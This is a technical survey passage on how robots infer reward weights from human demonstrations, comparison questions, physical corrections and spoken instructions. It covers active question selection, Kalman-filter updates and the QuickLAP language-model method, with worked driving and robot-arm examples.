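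Hoegerman and Losey tested a remedy with ten people who physically corrected a robot arm's motion several times in a row. One version of the learner treated the corrections as separate evidence. Another assumed that each correction built on the one before, and it estimated the weights more accurately. People often seemed to use one correction to fix mistakes in the previous one. The study is small, and the researchers told participants which behaviour to teach. This made the errors measurable but removed any uncertainty people might have about their own preferences.

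Preferences can also change during data collection. Suppose a hurried driver with weights w1 picks the brisk merge in 16 of 20 comparisons, then relaxes to w3 and picks it in 6 of the next 20. If the car's model treats the weights as constant, w2 has a probability of 0.99 after all 40 answers, even though the driver never had those weights. The standard update does not discount old answers, so the distribution narrows with each answer whether or not the preference is stable.

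A common way to reduce the influence of old evidence is to widen the belief distribution slightly before each update. Zhou and Biyik's filter does this with a term that assumes the parameters change by a small random amount between answers. They mention adapting to change as a strength of the approach, but their main experiments use simulated annotators with fixed preferences. The designer must also choose how large a change to assume. If it is too small, the belief adjusts too slowly when the driver's preferences change, and if it is too large, the car keeps losing information about preferences that have not changed.

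## Choosing which comparisons to ask a person for

A belief over the weights shows which of a person's preferences are still uncertain, so the robot can choose questions about those. The questions are usually comparisons, because good demonstrations can be hard to give, while a person can pick the better of two motions without being skilled at controlling the robot. When Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 people to steer the seven-jointed arm of a Fetch robot from a keyboard, many of them struggled to control it.

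The drawback of comparisons is that each answer carries little information. A choice between two options gives at most one bit, enough to halve a set of equally likely candidates. Singling out one of 1,000 weight vectors therefore takes about ten answers, even from a person who never errs, and noisy answers give much less than a bit. Active learning tries to compensate by selecting the questions whose answers should be most informative.

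### Removing volume from the belief

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied this idea to robots and cars that move continuously. Their algorithm synthesises both trajectories for each question instead of picking them from a list. It searches over motions that obey the system's dynamics, so the robot could carry out any trajectory the person sees.

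The search looks for the comparison whose answer is expected to remove the most volume from the belief about the reward weights. The removed volume is the amount by which the belief's total falls below one when Bayes' rule is applied to the answer without rescaling.

In the merging example, suppose the car gives w1, w2 and w3 equal priors and asks the driver to compare the brisk merge (A) with the gentle merge (B). If the driver picks B, the probabilities of w1, w2 and w3 before rescaling are about 0.07, 0.15 and 0.23. They add up to 0.447, so the answer removes 0.553. Picking A removes 0.447. The driver's predicted probability of picking A is 0.553 and of picking B is 0.447, so the expected removal is 2 × 0.553 × 0.447 ≈ 0.494.

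Finding the best series of questions is NP-hard, so the algorithm is greedy and looks only for the best next question. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of questions it needs to converge. In a driving simulation, the algorithm approached the true reward faster than methods that did not choose questions actively or did not synthesise them. They then ran a user study.

### The question that teaches nothing

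Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this score. A pair of identical trajectories achieves the highest possible value, although the answer cannot reveal anything. For two options, the proof takes four steps:

1. Let p be the probability, averaged over the belief, that the person picks the first option. That answer removes 1 − p of the belief, and the other answer removes p.
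2. The expected removal is therefore p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), which can also be written as 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)².
3. This is never more than 1/2, and it equals 1/2 when p = 1/2.
4. Identical trajectories have the same reward under every weight vector, so the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 1/2. Hence p = 1/2, and the score is at its maximum.

The answer multiplies every candidate's probability by 1/2, so rescaling restores the old belief exactly. In the merging example, showing the driver the brisk merge twice scores 0.5, higher than the 0.494 for comparing A with B.

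Bıyık and colleagues attribute the fact that volume removal still worked to its imperfect search. The search tends to get stuck at a question that is better than similar questions but not the best overall, and such a question can be far more informative than the true maximum.

The flaw arises when the score uses the exact Boltzmann probabilities. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) speeds up sampling with an approximation that gives an answer a factor of 1 under every weight vector that agrees with it and a smaller factor under the rest. If the score uses this approximation, a pair of identical options removes nothing and scores 0.

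Near-identical pairs are a more practical problem. Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast its user wants it to reach for plates, and the speed could be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal has the user choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, because a perfect observer's answer would rule out half the range. But a person cannot see the difference between those speeds.

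### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest information gain, which is the expected drop in the entropy H of the belief:

H(w) − E[H(w | answer)].

Bayes' rule gives P(w | answer) / P(w) = P(answer | w) / P(answer). Information gain is the average logarithm of the left-hand ratio, so it is also the average logarithm of the right-hand one:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

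The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, or how unpredictable the answer would be even to someone who knew the weights. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

For A against B, the robot's uncertainty about the answer is 0.992 bits and the driver's is 0.877 bits on average, so the question yields 0.115 bits of information. For the identical pair, both uncertainties are exactly 1 bit, so the question yields no information. The table also includes the two questions that involve waiting (W).

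| Question | P(first option) under w1, w2, w3 | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| A or B | 0.79, 0.56, 0.31 | 0.494 | 0.115 |
| B or W | 0.67, 0.56, 0.45 | 0.493 | 0.023 |
| A or W | 0.88, 0.62, 0.27 | 0.484 | 0.202 |

Comparing A with W is the best question by information gain because drivers with different weights give clearly different answers. It is the worst by volume removal because the car's predictions slightly favour A over W, and volume removal penalises that imbalance.

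Both scores take about the same amount of computation. Bıyık and colleagues compared them on four simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions for each and a pool of 500,000 precomputed questions. Learning the weights was faster with information gain on all four tasks. The table gives the average number of wrong answers per simulated user, meaning answers that went against the user's true reward.

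| Task | Information gain | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Driving | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Tossing an object into baskets | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Reaching with a Fetch arm | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Part of this advantage comes from how bad the volume-removal questions were. Questions chosen by information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions.

Fifteen people then answered questions about the simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 about a physical Fetch robot. Each received 15 questions from each method in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. On driving and tossing, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart and preferred the final motion learned through information gain. The Fetch study did not compare final motions. The researchers had asked everyone to rank the features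 beforehand to encourage consistent answers, which probably made the task easier than it would be for an ordinary user.

An "about equal" button helps both methods. In Bıyık and colleagues' model, people use it more often when the rewards are close. With their setting for how large a difference must be for people to notice it, a driver with weights w1 would press the button 33% of the time when comparing A with B, and the chance of a wrong answer would fall from 21% to 9%. In the simulations, the button reduced the number of wrong answers on every task. It also stops volume removal from ranking a pair of identical options as the best question, because the three possible answers are not equally likely for such a pair.

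Information gain depends on the assumed model of human choice. If β is too high, the formula underestimates how hard it is to choose between similar options, and the robot asks questions that people cannot answer reliably. In a later journal article, Bıyık and colleagues mention research suggesting that easy questions can mislead people into thinking the robot has not understood what it has already learned.

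### Demonstrations first

In that journal article, Bıyık and colleagues also prove that a robot should collect demonstrations before it asks questions. A person gives the same demonstration whatever the robot has asked, but a robot that has already seen the demonstration can avoid asking about what it showed.

Simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions agreed with the theorem, although the difference was small. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more. In separate tests with volume removal, one demonstration followed by ten questions was as informative as 30 questions alone in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with a Fetch arm.

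More demonstrations did not always help. On the Fetch task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, starting with three was worse than starting with one. The theorem assumes that people demonstrate as the Boltzmann model predicts. Poor demonstrations can concentrate the belief on the wrong weights, and later answers must then correct it.

The 15 people who steered the arm from a keyboard compared two ways to train it. One used five demonstrations and Bayesian IRL, and the other used one demonstration and 15 questions chosen by volume removal. They thought the arm did the task better with the second method, and they preferred that method. The first method often gave so much weight to avoiding an obstacle that the arm did not reach for its goal when the obstacle was closer than in training. However, people did not rate the second method as easier to use, and several complained about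 waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

### When to stop asking

Each question takes up a person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when the result is negative for every remaining question. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 bits. The car first asks about A and W, which yields 0.202 bits. If the driver keeps choosing A, asking again would yield 0.16 bits, then 0.11, then 0.07, so the car stops after three answers.

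The proof relies on information having diminishing returns. If the answers to a fixed list of questions depend only on the weights, a later question gives no more information on average than it would have given at the start. So if no single question is now informative enough to justify asking it, no list of questions is either.

In simulations, the rule stopped close to the best moment, but the researchers had first tuned the cost on 100 simulated users with known weights. For a real person, a designer has to decide, without guidance from the theory, how many bits of information a minute of that person's time is worth.

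Both theorems are also weaker when a robot asks several questions, because it adapts each question to earlier answers. A question with little value of its own may help the robot choose the next one, so a series can be worth asking even when no single question is. Choosing the best question each time also does not guarantee the best series, so the proof that demonstrations should come first is conclusive only for a single question.

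The 2019 paper claimed that choosing questions greedily by information gain comes close to the best possible series. The journal article withdraws this claim because the property needed for adaptive questions does not hold. It adds that the earlier guarantee for volume removal means little for learning, since it measures volume in an unnormalized belief.

### Asking in batches

The 45-second wait occurs because, after each answer, the computer has to sample from the updated belief and search for two new trajectories. With seven controls over 19 time steps, a pair of arm motions has 266 numbers to optimise. In 2024, Biyik and colleagues could not synthesise questions for the Fetch arm in a reasonable time. On four other tasks, synthesising one question took 36 to 146 seconds.

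They instead choose ten questions at once from a pool of 500,000. This reduced the average time to less than four seconds per question, and several people with similar preferences can answer in parallel. However, the answers to the first nine questions in a batch cannot inform the choice of the last.

Choosing the ten questions with the highest information gain works badly because they tend to be nearly identical. Considering every possible batch is infeasible, since even a shortlist of 200 questions contains about 2 × 10¹⁶ batches of ten.

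The best of the methods they tested uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that makes varied sets more likely. It gives each question a score q, based on its information gain, and each pair of questions a similarity s between 0 and 1. For a batch of two, the probability is proportional to q₁²q₂²(1 − s²), which is zero if the questions are identical and highest when both are informative and they differ. The algorithm builds the batch one question at a time, each time adding the question that most increases the batch's probability.

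Biyik and colleagues tested six batch methods on five simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions each. The determinantal method did significantly better than the others on four tasks. On the spacecraft task, a simpler rule worked best, which repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one. Choosing questions by information gain alone did worst overall.

Ten people also answered 150 questions each about driving and another 150 about tossing, chosen using the simpler rule with volume removal. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing. Eight of the ten had similar driving preferences. One of the other two preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near-misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The study shows that the method can learn from real people, but it had no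 group with random questions, so it doesn't show how many questions the method saved.

### Choosing questions by their effect on behaviour

Volume removal and information gain both try to reduce uncertainty about the weights, as *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) notes. But some of that uncertainty makes no difference to what the robot does. Suppose the car has ruled out w3 and assigns equal probability to w1 and w2. Asking the person to compare A and W again would still yield 0.067 bits of information about the weights, even though the brisk merge is the best option under both w1 and w2.

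*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) chooses questions by regret instead. Regret measures how much worse the robot's path is than the best one when the robot plans with the wrong weights. For each pair of candidate weight vectors, the algorithm finds the best path under each vector, then computes the regret of following that path when the other vector is correct. It adds the two regrets, multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both candidates, and shows the person the pair of paths with the highest result.

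Wilde and colleagues define regret as a ratio, but a simple difference in reward is enough for the merging example. With equal priors, w1 and w3 are the most important pair, because waiting when w1 is true loses 2.0 and merging briskly when w3 is true loses 1.0, for a total of 3.0. The total is 1.5 for w2 and w3 and zero for w1 and w2. The car therefore asks the person to compare A and W, as it would under information gain, but once w3 is ruled out, it has no reason to ask anything else because the remaining pair has zero regret.

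They compared regret with information gain in 200 simulated runs of ten questions on each of three tasks. On a driving task with four features, information gain estimated the weights more accurately, but the two methods produced about equally good paths. Regret produced better paths for most of the run, and information gain produced slightly better ones at the end.

Regret did clearly better on the larger tasks. With a longer list of driving features, its typical path was almost optimal after eight questions. Information gain made little progress after the sixth question, and its median path was still about 5% worse than the best one after the tenth. On the third task, a mobile robot had to learn 19 weights, 18 of them for areas that a user had marked as desirable or undesirable. Regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions. The two methods estimated the weights equally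 badly on this task.

The regret questions were also easier to answer, although the method is not designed to make them so. Two paths with a large regret between them differ in ways that matter to the person. The tests involved only simulated users, whose chance of answering correctly on the four-feature task averaged 94%, compared with 84% for questions chosen by information gain.

A difference in weights that is harmless in one scene may matter in another. Wilde and colleagues tested this by changing where the other car started. On the four-feature task, the error of a learned path in the original scene had a correlation of 0.92 with its error in new scenes, compared with 0.28 for the error in the weights. For the mobile robot, neither measure predicted the path's error when the start and goal changed, because a trip through some areas gives no information about the others.

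### Designing the situation as well as the trajectories

Changing the situation a question describes can also make the answer more informative. If a tight bend in the slip road doubles the discomfort of merging, the brisk merge has features (3, −4) and a reward of 1.6 under w1, −0.5 under w2 and −2.6 under w3. Comparing it with waiting now yields 0.327 bits instead of 0.202. The comparison also separates w1 from w2, which rank the same option first on the ordinary road.

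Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, automated this idea for robots that plan delivery routes. The inner loop of their method, CRED, draws weight vectors from the belief, keeps a varied subset, and trains a policy for each as if its weights were the true ones. It runs the policies and picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. The outer loop searches for an environment that maximises this gain, using Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate.

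The researchers tested CRED on two navigation tasks with ten simulated users. The first task used a grid of 15 by 15 cells with brick, gravel, sand and grass. The robot learned on variations of one map, and the researchers tested the weights on three others. In the second task, the robot learned on a small invented network of 9 junctions and 12 streets, and they tested the weights on real street maps. The table shows how far the average total reward in the test environments fell short of the best possible.

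| Method | Terrain grid | Street maps |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen from random trajectories | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Trajectories based on the average weights | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| Average weights, with environment design | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Varied weights, without environment design | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| CRED (varied weights and environment design) | 0.70% | 0.01% |

CRED converged within 15 questions. The best alternative needed about 25 and did not always converge. Tung and colleagues report that CRED's lead over every other method was statistically significant on the terrain grid but not on the street maps, where most methods were already close to the optimum.

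Neither half of CRED beat the random trajectories by itself. One explanation is that a new environment helps only if the trajectories in it show different preferences, which requires both varied preferences and an environment where they lead to different trajectories. The random trajectories also did not have to reach the goal, so they covered a wider range of features.

CRED takes a lot of computation because it trains a policy for every weight vector it considers in every environment. These tests assume that people judge an imagined street by the same weights as a real one, which simulated users do by construction.

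### When random questions do as well

Active selection helps little when most of the available questions are already good. In the merging example, a random choice among the three real pairs yields 0.113 bits on average, more than half of what the best pair yields. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active and random selection for language models, where candidate answers from a well-trained model already form a rich pool. With the same number of comparisons for each method, it finds that random selection is hard to improve on.

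The selection rule and the quality of the belief both matter. Zhou and Biyik tried three selection rules with five ways of representing uncertainty in a neural network reward. Information gain was the only rule with which active questions matched or beat random ones for all five. On these tasks, their own filter did at least as well with random questions as the other four methods did with active ones, so improving the belief helped at least as much as improving the questions.

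Active selection can also fail when the search doesn't find a good question. In Biyik and colleagues' tests, synthesising questions one at a time did poorly on the tossing and spacecraft tasks for this reason, and choosing from a fixed pool avoided the problem. Random questions need no search, but many are redundant, and learning from them was slower than learning from batches in the first four minutes.

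A robot that chooses questions using its current belief can be slow to notice that the belief is wrong. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) points out that if people neglected some features in their demonstrations, the robot uses its early questions to correct its initial belief. If that belief is confidently wrong about a feature, questions about the feature seem to offer almost no information, so the robot puts off asking them. Random questions do not depend on the belief, so some will test that feature anyway.

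## Updating the weights from physical corrections and spoken instructions

A comparison question interrupts the robot's work, whereas a person who sees a problem can correct the robot while it is working. For example, if a robot arm carries a mug to a table so high that the mug would break if it slipped, someone sitting nearby can push the arm down.

When pushed, many robots that share a space with people yield and then return to their original path. Under impedance control, the usual method, the arm behaves as if springs and dampers tied it to its planned trajectory, so a person who wants a different path has to keep pushing until the task is over. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that people usually push on purpose, because the robot is optimising the wrong reward. Their robot treats the push as evidence about the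 reward weights and replans the rest of the task while it is still moving.

### From a push to new weights

A push is a force at one moment, but the weights apply to the features of a whole trajectory. The robot therefore first converts the force into the trajectory the person presumably wanted:

ξ(corrected) = ξ(planned) + cA⁻¹U.

Here U holds the force at the current time step and zeros at all others, the matrix A determines how the push spreads along the path, and c sets the size of the resulting change. With one common choice of A, a push that lowers the middle of a path by 20 centimetres lowers the points halfway between the middle and each end by 10 centimetres and leaves the ends in place.

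The next step is a Boltzmann model of the corrected trajectory:

P(ξ(corrected) | w) ∝ exp(w·Φ(ξ(corrected)) − λ‖ξ(corrected) − ξ(planned)‖²).

The λ term reflects the effort of a large correction. As with demonstrations, the normalising sum runs over all possible trajectories. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate it around the planned trajectory, which leaves a log-likelihood of

w·[Φ(ξ(corrected)) − Φ(ξ(planned))]

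plus an effort term that does not depend on w. The prior is a bell curve with variance α around the current weights ŵ. Writing ΔΦ for the difference in feature counts, the most probable weights maximise

w·ΔΦ − ‖w − ŵ‖² / (2α).

Setting the derivative ΔΦ − (w − ŵ)/α to zero gives the update rule:

w = ŵ + α[Φ(ξ(corrected)) − Φ(ξ(planned))].

This update closely resembles the maximum-entropy gradient, with the planned trajectory in place of the model's expected feature counts. But the approximation makes the log-likelihood linear in w, so only the prior limits the step. The same feature difference therefore moves the weights equally far however much the robot has already learned, and learning stops when the person stops pushing.

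For example, suppose a planned path has five points, all 40 centimetres above the table. One feature is closeness to the table (1 minus the height in metres), and the other is how upright the mug is (1 when fully upright). The planned feature counts are (3.0, 5.0). A person pushes the middle of the path down by 20 centimetres, so the heights become 40, 30, 20, 30 and 40, and accidentally tilts the mug a little. The corrected feature counts are (3.4, 4.8). With weights of (0, 1) and α = 0.5, the update gives

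(0, 1) + 0.5 × (0.4, −0.2) = (0.2, 0.9).

The robot then replans. If the reward also includes a fixed penalty equal to the sum of the squared height changes between neighbouring points, the best heights are now 40, 25, 20, 25 and 40. At two points, the new path is lower than the one the person's push implied. The arm would also move closer to a second table further along, whereas a robot that only adopted the deformed path would not. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared these two kinds of robot in a simulation where the user wanted coffee kept away from a laptop. The learning robot needed fewer corrections, and after four it followed the desired path by itself.

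Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people and a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. The tasks were to keep the cup upright, carry it closer to the table, and keep it away from a laptop, and each motion took 15 seconds. Everyone tried each task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control alone. Learning significantly reduced the force people used, the time they spent pushing and the deviation from the desired behaviour (p < 0.0001 for each). The table gives the participants' average ratings on a seven-point scale, where higher is better.

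| Rating | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Required little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Collaborated with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The difference in the last row is not significant. One participant said that after a hard push the robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode".

The study is good evidence that learning from pushes works better than ignoring them, but it is a weak test of how the robot interprets them, because each task had only one weight to learn. The researchers also showed participants the desired path beforehand, so participants weren't teaching their own preferences.

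### Statement, slip or side effect

In the example above, the person wanted the mug lower but tilted it by accident, so the update reduced the weight on keeping it upright as well. This problem is common with arms that have many joints, because it is hard to change one aspect of their motion without changing others.

Losey and colleagues address it by assuming that each push is meant to change a single feature. An ideal push to correct only weight i would alter the feature counts in the same direction as a change in that weight would. The robot should therefore pick the feature whose direction best matches the observed ΔΦ. Those directions take too long to compute during a task, so they assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight whose feature changed most. In the example, the weights become (0.2, 1.0) instead of (0.2, 0.9).

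The rule works only if the features have comparable scales, since otherwise a change of unit could determine which one "changed most". A person can still correct several features during a task, because each time step can update a different weight.

In simulations with a user who corrected the robot perfectly, updating all the weights at once and updating one at a time performed identically. Another simulated user wanted the cup closer to the table but tended to pull it towards their own body too. This user had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated all the weights, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. Most of the extra effort went into undoing what the robot had wrongly learned about distance from the person.

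The results with real people were mixed. Twelve participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high and, in a harder task, also held it at the wrong angle. On both tasks, updating one weight at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction than updating all the weights together (p < 0.0001 for each weight). On the harder task, the final weights were also closer to the intended ones. But when only the height was wrong, updating one weight at a time kept the cup's angle closer to the ideal and made the final height worse (p < 0.001).

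This may be because a clumsy push can tilt the cup more than it lowers it. If ΔΦ were (0.2, −0.3), the rule would attribute the whole push to the angle, change the weight that was already right and discard the evidence about height. Participants did find that the one-at-a-time robot updated its weights more in line with what they intended (p = 0.031) and that they had less to undo (p < 0.01). But they used about the same amount of time and force with both robots, and did not feel more successful with either.

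A push can also be a side effect of an earlier one, as Hoegerman and Losey saw in their tests with people. Both they and Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, interpret successive corrections together. The basic rule updates the weights at every time step of contact and treats each step as independent evidence, so a slow push counts as more evidence than a quick one. Some pushes have a cause that none of the robot's features describes, which Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) study in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*.

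### Keeping the uncertainty after each correction

Like maximum-entropy IRL, the update rule returns a single weight vector with no measure of uncertainty. Suppose a person pushes a robot arm away from a laptop next to a table, and the new path avoids both. This correction gives good evidence about the laptop but very little about the table.

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, replace the fixed step size α with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. The filter stores an estimate of the weights and a covariance matrix. It treats the corrected feature counts as a noisy measurement of what the best trajectory under the person's weights would have. For a single weight with variance v, the step size K and the new variance are

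K = vH / (H²v + N), v(new) = (1 − KH)v.

H is how much the feature count of the best path changes when the weight changes, and N is the variance of the noise in people's corrections. Like Zhou and Biyik's filter, this one adds a little to v before each update.

Suppose both weights start with a variance of 1, and N = 0.25. The planned path runs close to the laptop, so H = 1 for the laptop weight, and its variance falls to 0.2. The path hardly depends on the table weight, so H = 0.1 there, and the variance only falls to 0.96. This gives the robot a reason to seek corrections near the table. If no more corrections are available, it can plan cautiously by considering weights one standard deviation above and below its estimate.

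The variance does not depend on what the person does. If H stays the same, two opposite pushes leave the same variance as two that agree. This lets the robot work out in advance which situation would be most informative, for example where to place a virtual laptop, but it also means that contradictory corrections never increase the variance.

In simulations with 48 arrangements of the laptop, table and starting position, the filter learned faster than the fixed-step rule, although both had the same average step size. Choosing the arrangement actively helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and the other poorly. The simulated users moved only the worst point of each path, which violates the filter's noise assumptions, so the method tolerates some violation of them. Losey and O'Malley did not test it with people.

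### One belief from several kinds of evidence

People do not have to choose between demonstrating, correcting and answering questions. If the features are known and the three kinds of evidence are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule combines them by multiplication, as Mehta and Losey (2022) set out in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*:

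P(w | all evidence) ∝ P(demonstrations | w) × P(corrections | w) × P(comparisons | w) × P(w).

In the earlier example of the merging driver, the weights w1 = (0.8, 0.2), w2 = (0.5, 0.5) and w3 = (0.2, 0.8) have equal priors. The driver first demonstrates a brisk merge, when they could also have merged gently or waited. Later, the car starts a brisk merge and the driver brakes to turn it into a gentle one, at an effort penalty of 0.5. Finally, the driver picks the gentle merge over the brisk one in a comparison. The top three rows of the table give the likelihoods at β = 1.

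| | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of the brisk merge | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Correction from brisk to gentle | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Comparison won by the gentle merge | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Belief after all three | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Belief if β = 5 for the demonstration | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.01 |

Each kind of evidence can have its own β. In the last row, the designer has set the demonstration's β too high, so a single demonstration almost rules out w3, even though the correction and the comparison both favour it. The driver would have to pick the gentle merge about nine more times to restore w3's odds against w2. This is a realistic danger because people may drive more assertively than they want the car to drive.

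Mehta and Losey's own method uses a neural network instead of known features. It trains the network to score each human input above slightly altered versions of that input, so the number of alterations generated for each type of input determines how much that type counts. They gave all types equal importance. In a test with 15 simulated users, each giving six inputs, two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to better arm motions than six inputs of only one or two types. With all three types, the method performed about as well as a Bayesian learner that knew the relevant features from the start.

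### Speech as evidence about the weights

A spoken instruction can clarify which preference a physical correction was meant to express. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the two for a car that learns while a person supervises it. If the driver steers away from a traffic cone, the car gets further from the cone but also leaves the centre of its lane. An update based on the steering alone would raise the weight on distance from cones and lower the weight on lane alignment. If the driver also says "Steer clear of the cone", it is clear that the correction was meant to avoid the cone.

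QuickLAP uses two calls to a general-purpose language model, GPT-4o in the experiments:

1. The car computes ΔΦ from the steering correction, as before.
2. One prompt contains the driver's words and the change in each feature. The model returns a 1 for every feature the words concern and a 0 for every other feature.
3. Another prompt also includes the current weights. For each feature, the model returns a proposed shift d in the weight and a confidence m between 0 and 1.
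4. A formula combines the shift with the steering correction.

The formula treats the proposed shift as a noisy measurement of the gap between the driver's weights and the car's. Let x be the change in one weight. Its log-probability, up to a constant, is

xΔΦ − x²/(2v) − (d − x)²/(2σ²).

The terms represent the steering correction, the prior and the speech. The prior variance v is about α for a feature that the words concern and close to zero for any other, which effectively freezes that weight. The speech variance σ² shrinks as confidence grows; with a scale of 1, σ is roughly (1 − m)/m. Setting the derivative to zero gives

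x = (σ²ΔΦ + d) / (σ²/v + 1).

When confidence is near 0, σ² is very large and x approaches vΔΦ, which is the update rule for pushes alone. As confidence approaches 1, x approaches d, so the spoken instruction mostly determines x.

In the table's example, the correction changes cone distance by 0.3 and lane alignment by −0.2, with α = 1. The language model's outputs are illustrative. For "Be careful", it marks both features as relevant and proposes shifts of 0.5 and 0, with a confidence of 0.3. For "Steer clear of the cone", it marks only cone distance as relevant and proposes a shift of 1.5, with a confidence of 0.9.

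| Evidence | Change in cone weight | Change in lane weight |
|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| Steering and "Be careful" | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| Steering and "Steer clear of the cone" | +1.49 | 0.00 |

QuickLAP also caps the proposed shift for each feature at five times the size of the change in that feature. This prevents wild updates, but words about a feature the steering did not affect then have no influence. For example, if a driver says "and slow down" without touching the pedals, the instruction does not change the car's weight on speed.

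The formula has two other weaknesses. The language model receives ΔΦ as input when it proposes a shift, so the same steering correction can count twice, once directly and once through the proposed shift. Unlike Losey and O'Malley's filter, QuickLAP also does not carry its uncertainty forward. The prior variance depends only on whether the current instruction concerns the feature, so a weight that many earlier corrections have confirmed can change as easily as a new one.

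### Tests in simulation and with drivers

Abi Nader and colleagues ran 600 driving simulations in four scenes, with six phrases that ranged from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". The table gives the error in the learned weights after four corrections. "Filtered steering" uses the language model only to select the relevant features and ignores the proposed shifts.

| Scene | Steering alone | Filtered steering | QuickLAP |
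|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Three lanes, with another car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Four lanes, with several cars | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

QuickLAP reduces the error by over 70%, its headline figure, in the two simpler scenes, and by 23% and 35% in the other two. The proposed shifts account for much of the benefit, since selecting features alone helps little in the busier scenes.

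These simulations do not show that the steering correction has to enter the formula. A version that used only the language model's proposed shifts did about as well as QuickLAP, with an error of 0.202 in the four-lane scene. On a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a block, the errors were 0.043 for this version, 0.044 for QuickLAP, and 0.102 for physical corrections alone. However, the language model's input in both this version and QuickLAP included how the correction had changed the features.

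A pilot study with 12 expert users of the simulated arm had similar results, but a driving study with 15 non-experts did not. The non-experts saw the desired behaviour, then taught it to the car using a steering wheel, pedals and speech. QuickLAP learned behaviour significantly closer to the target than speech alone (p = 0.015) or steering alone (p = 0.040), and participants ranked it above both. They also found it more understandable and collaborative than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

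The simulated phrases matched the car's features, while real drivers said things like "move to the right lane", which corresponds to no single feature. A learner that relies on speech alone still has to turn such a sentence into weights. QuickLAP can assign the sentence a low confidence and rely on the steering instead. This works only if the confidence is accurate, which Abi Nader and colleagues assumed but did not test separately.

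### How words and pushes clarify each other

"Be careful" doesn't mention a feature, so the language model has to infer its meaning from the situation. When Abi Nader and colleagues withheld the feature changes from the model, it could not interpret vague phrases reliably and the error rose. With that information, "Be careful" reduced the average error from 0.51 to 0.28, while "Steer clear of the cone" reduced it to 0.17. Context can also help when a word is misheard. One participant's "cone" sounded like "coin", but the update was still correct because there was a cone on the road and no coin.

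Some ambiguity remains when the physical correction and the spoken instruction are vague in the same way. In the example calculation, adding "Be careful" leaves the lane weight almost as wrong as steering alone does, because the words could refer to either feature that the driver changed.

The two signals can also conflict. One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while accidentally steering towards it, and QuickLAP avoided the wrong update that steering alone would have caused. But the formula resolves conflicts by confidence alone. Suppose the steering had reduced cone distance by 0.3. The cone weight would still rise by 1.48 with a proposed shift of 1.5 at a confidence of 0.9, but it would fall by 0.18 with a shift of 0.5 at a confidence of 0.3. The disagreement itself would not make the car less certain in either case, or prompt it to ask what the driver meant.

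Asking would also take time. In the studies, recording, transcribing and interpreting an utterance took about three to six seconds, in which a car at 25 metres per second travels 70 to 150 metres. Abi Nader and colleagues expect smaller models and faster transcription to cut this to less than a second. Until then, the driver has to steer around the current cone, though the instruction can improve how the car passes the next one.

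## How the weights determine a plan or a trained policy

Reward weights only rank trajectories. To produce behaviour, a computer has to find a trajectory or a policy that ranks highly. It can make a new plan at every moment, train a policy for one weight vector, or train a single policy that takes the weights as an input. The choice determines how quickly a car can respond when its estimate of the weights changes.

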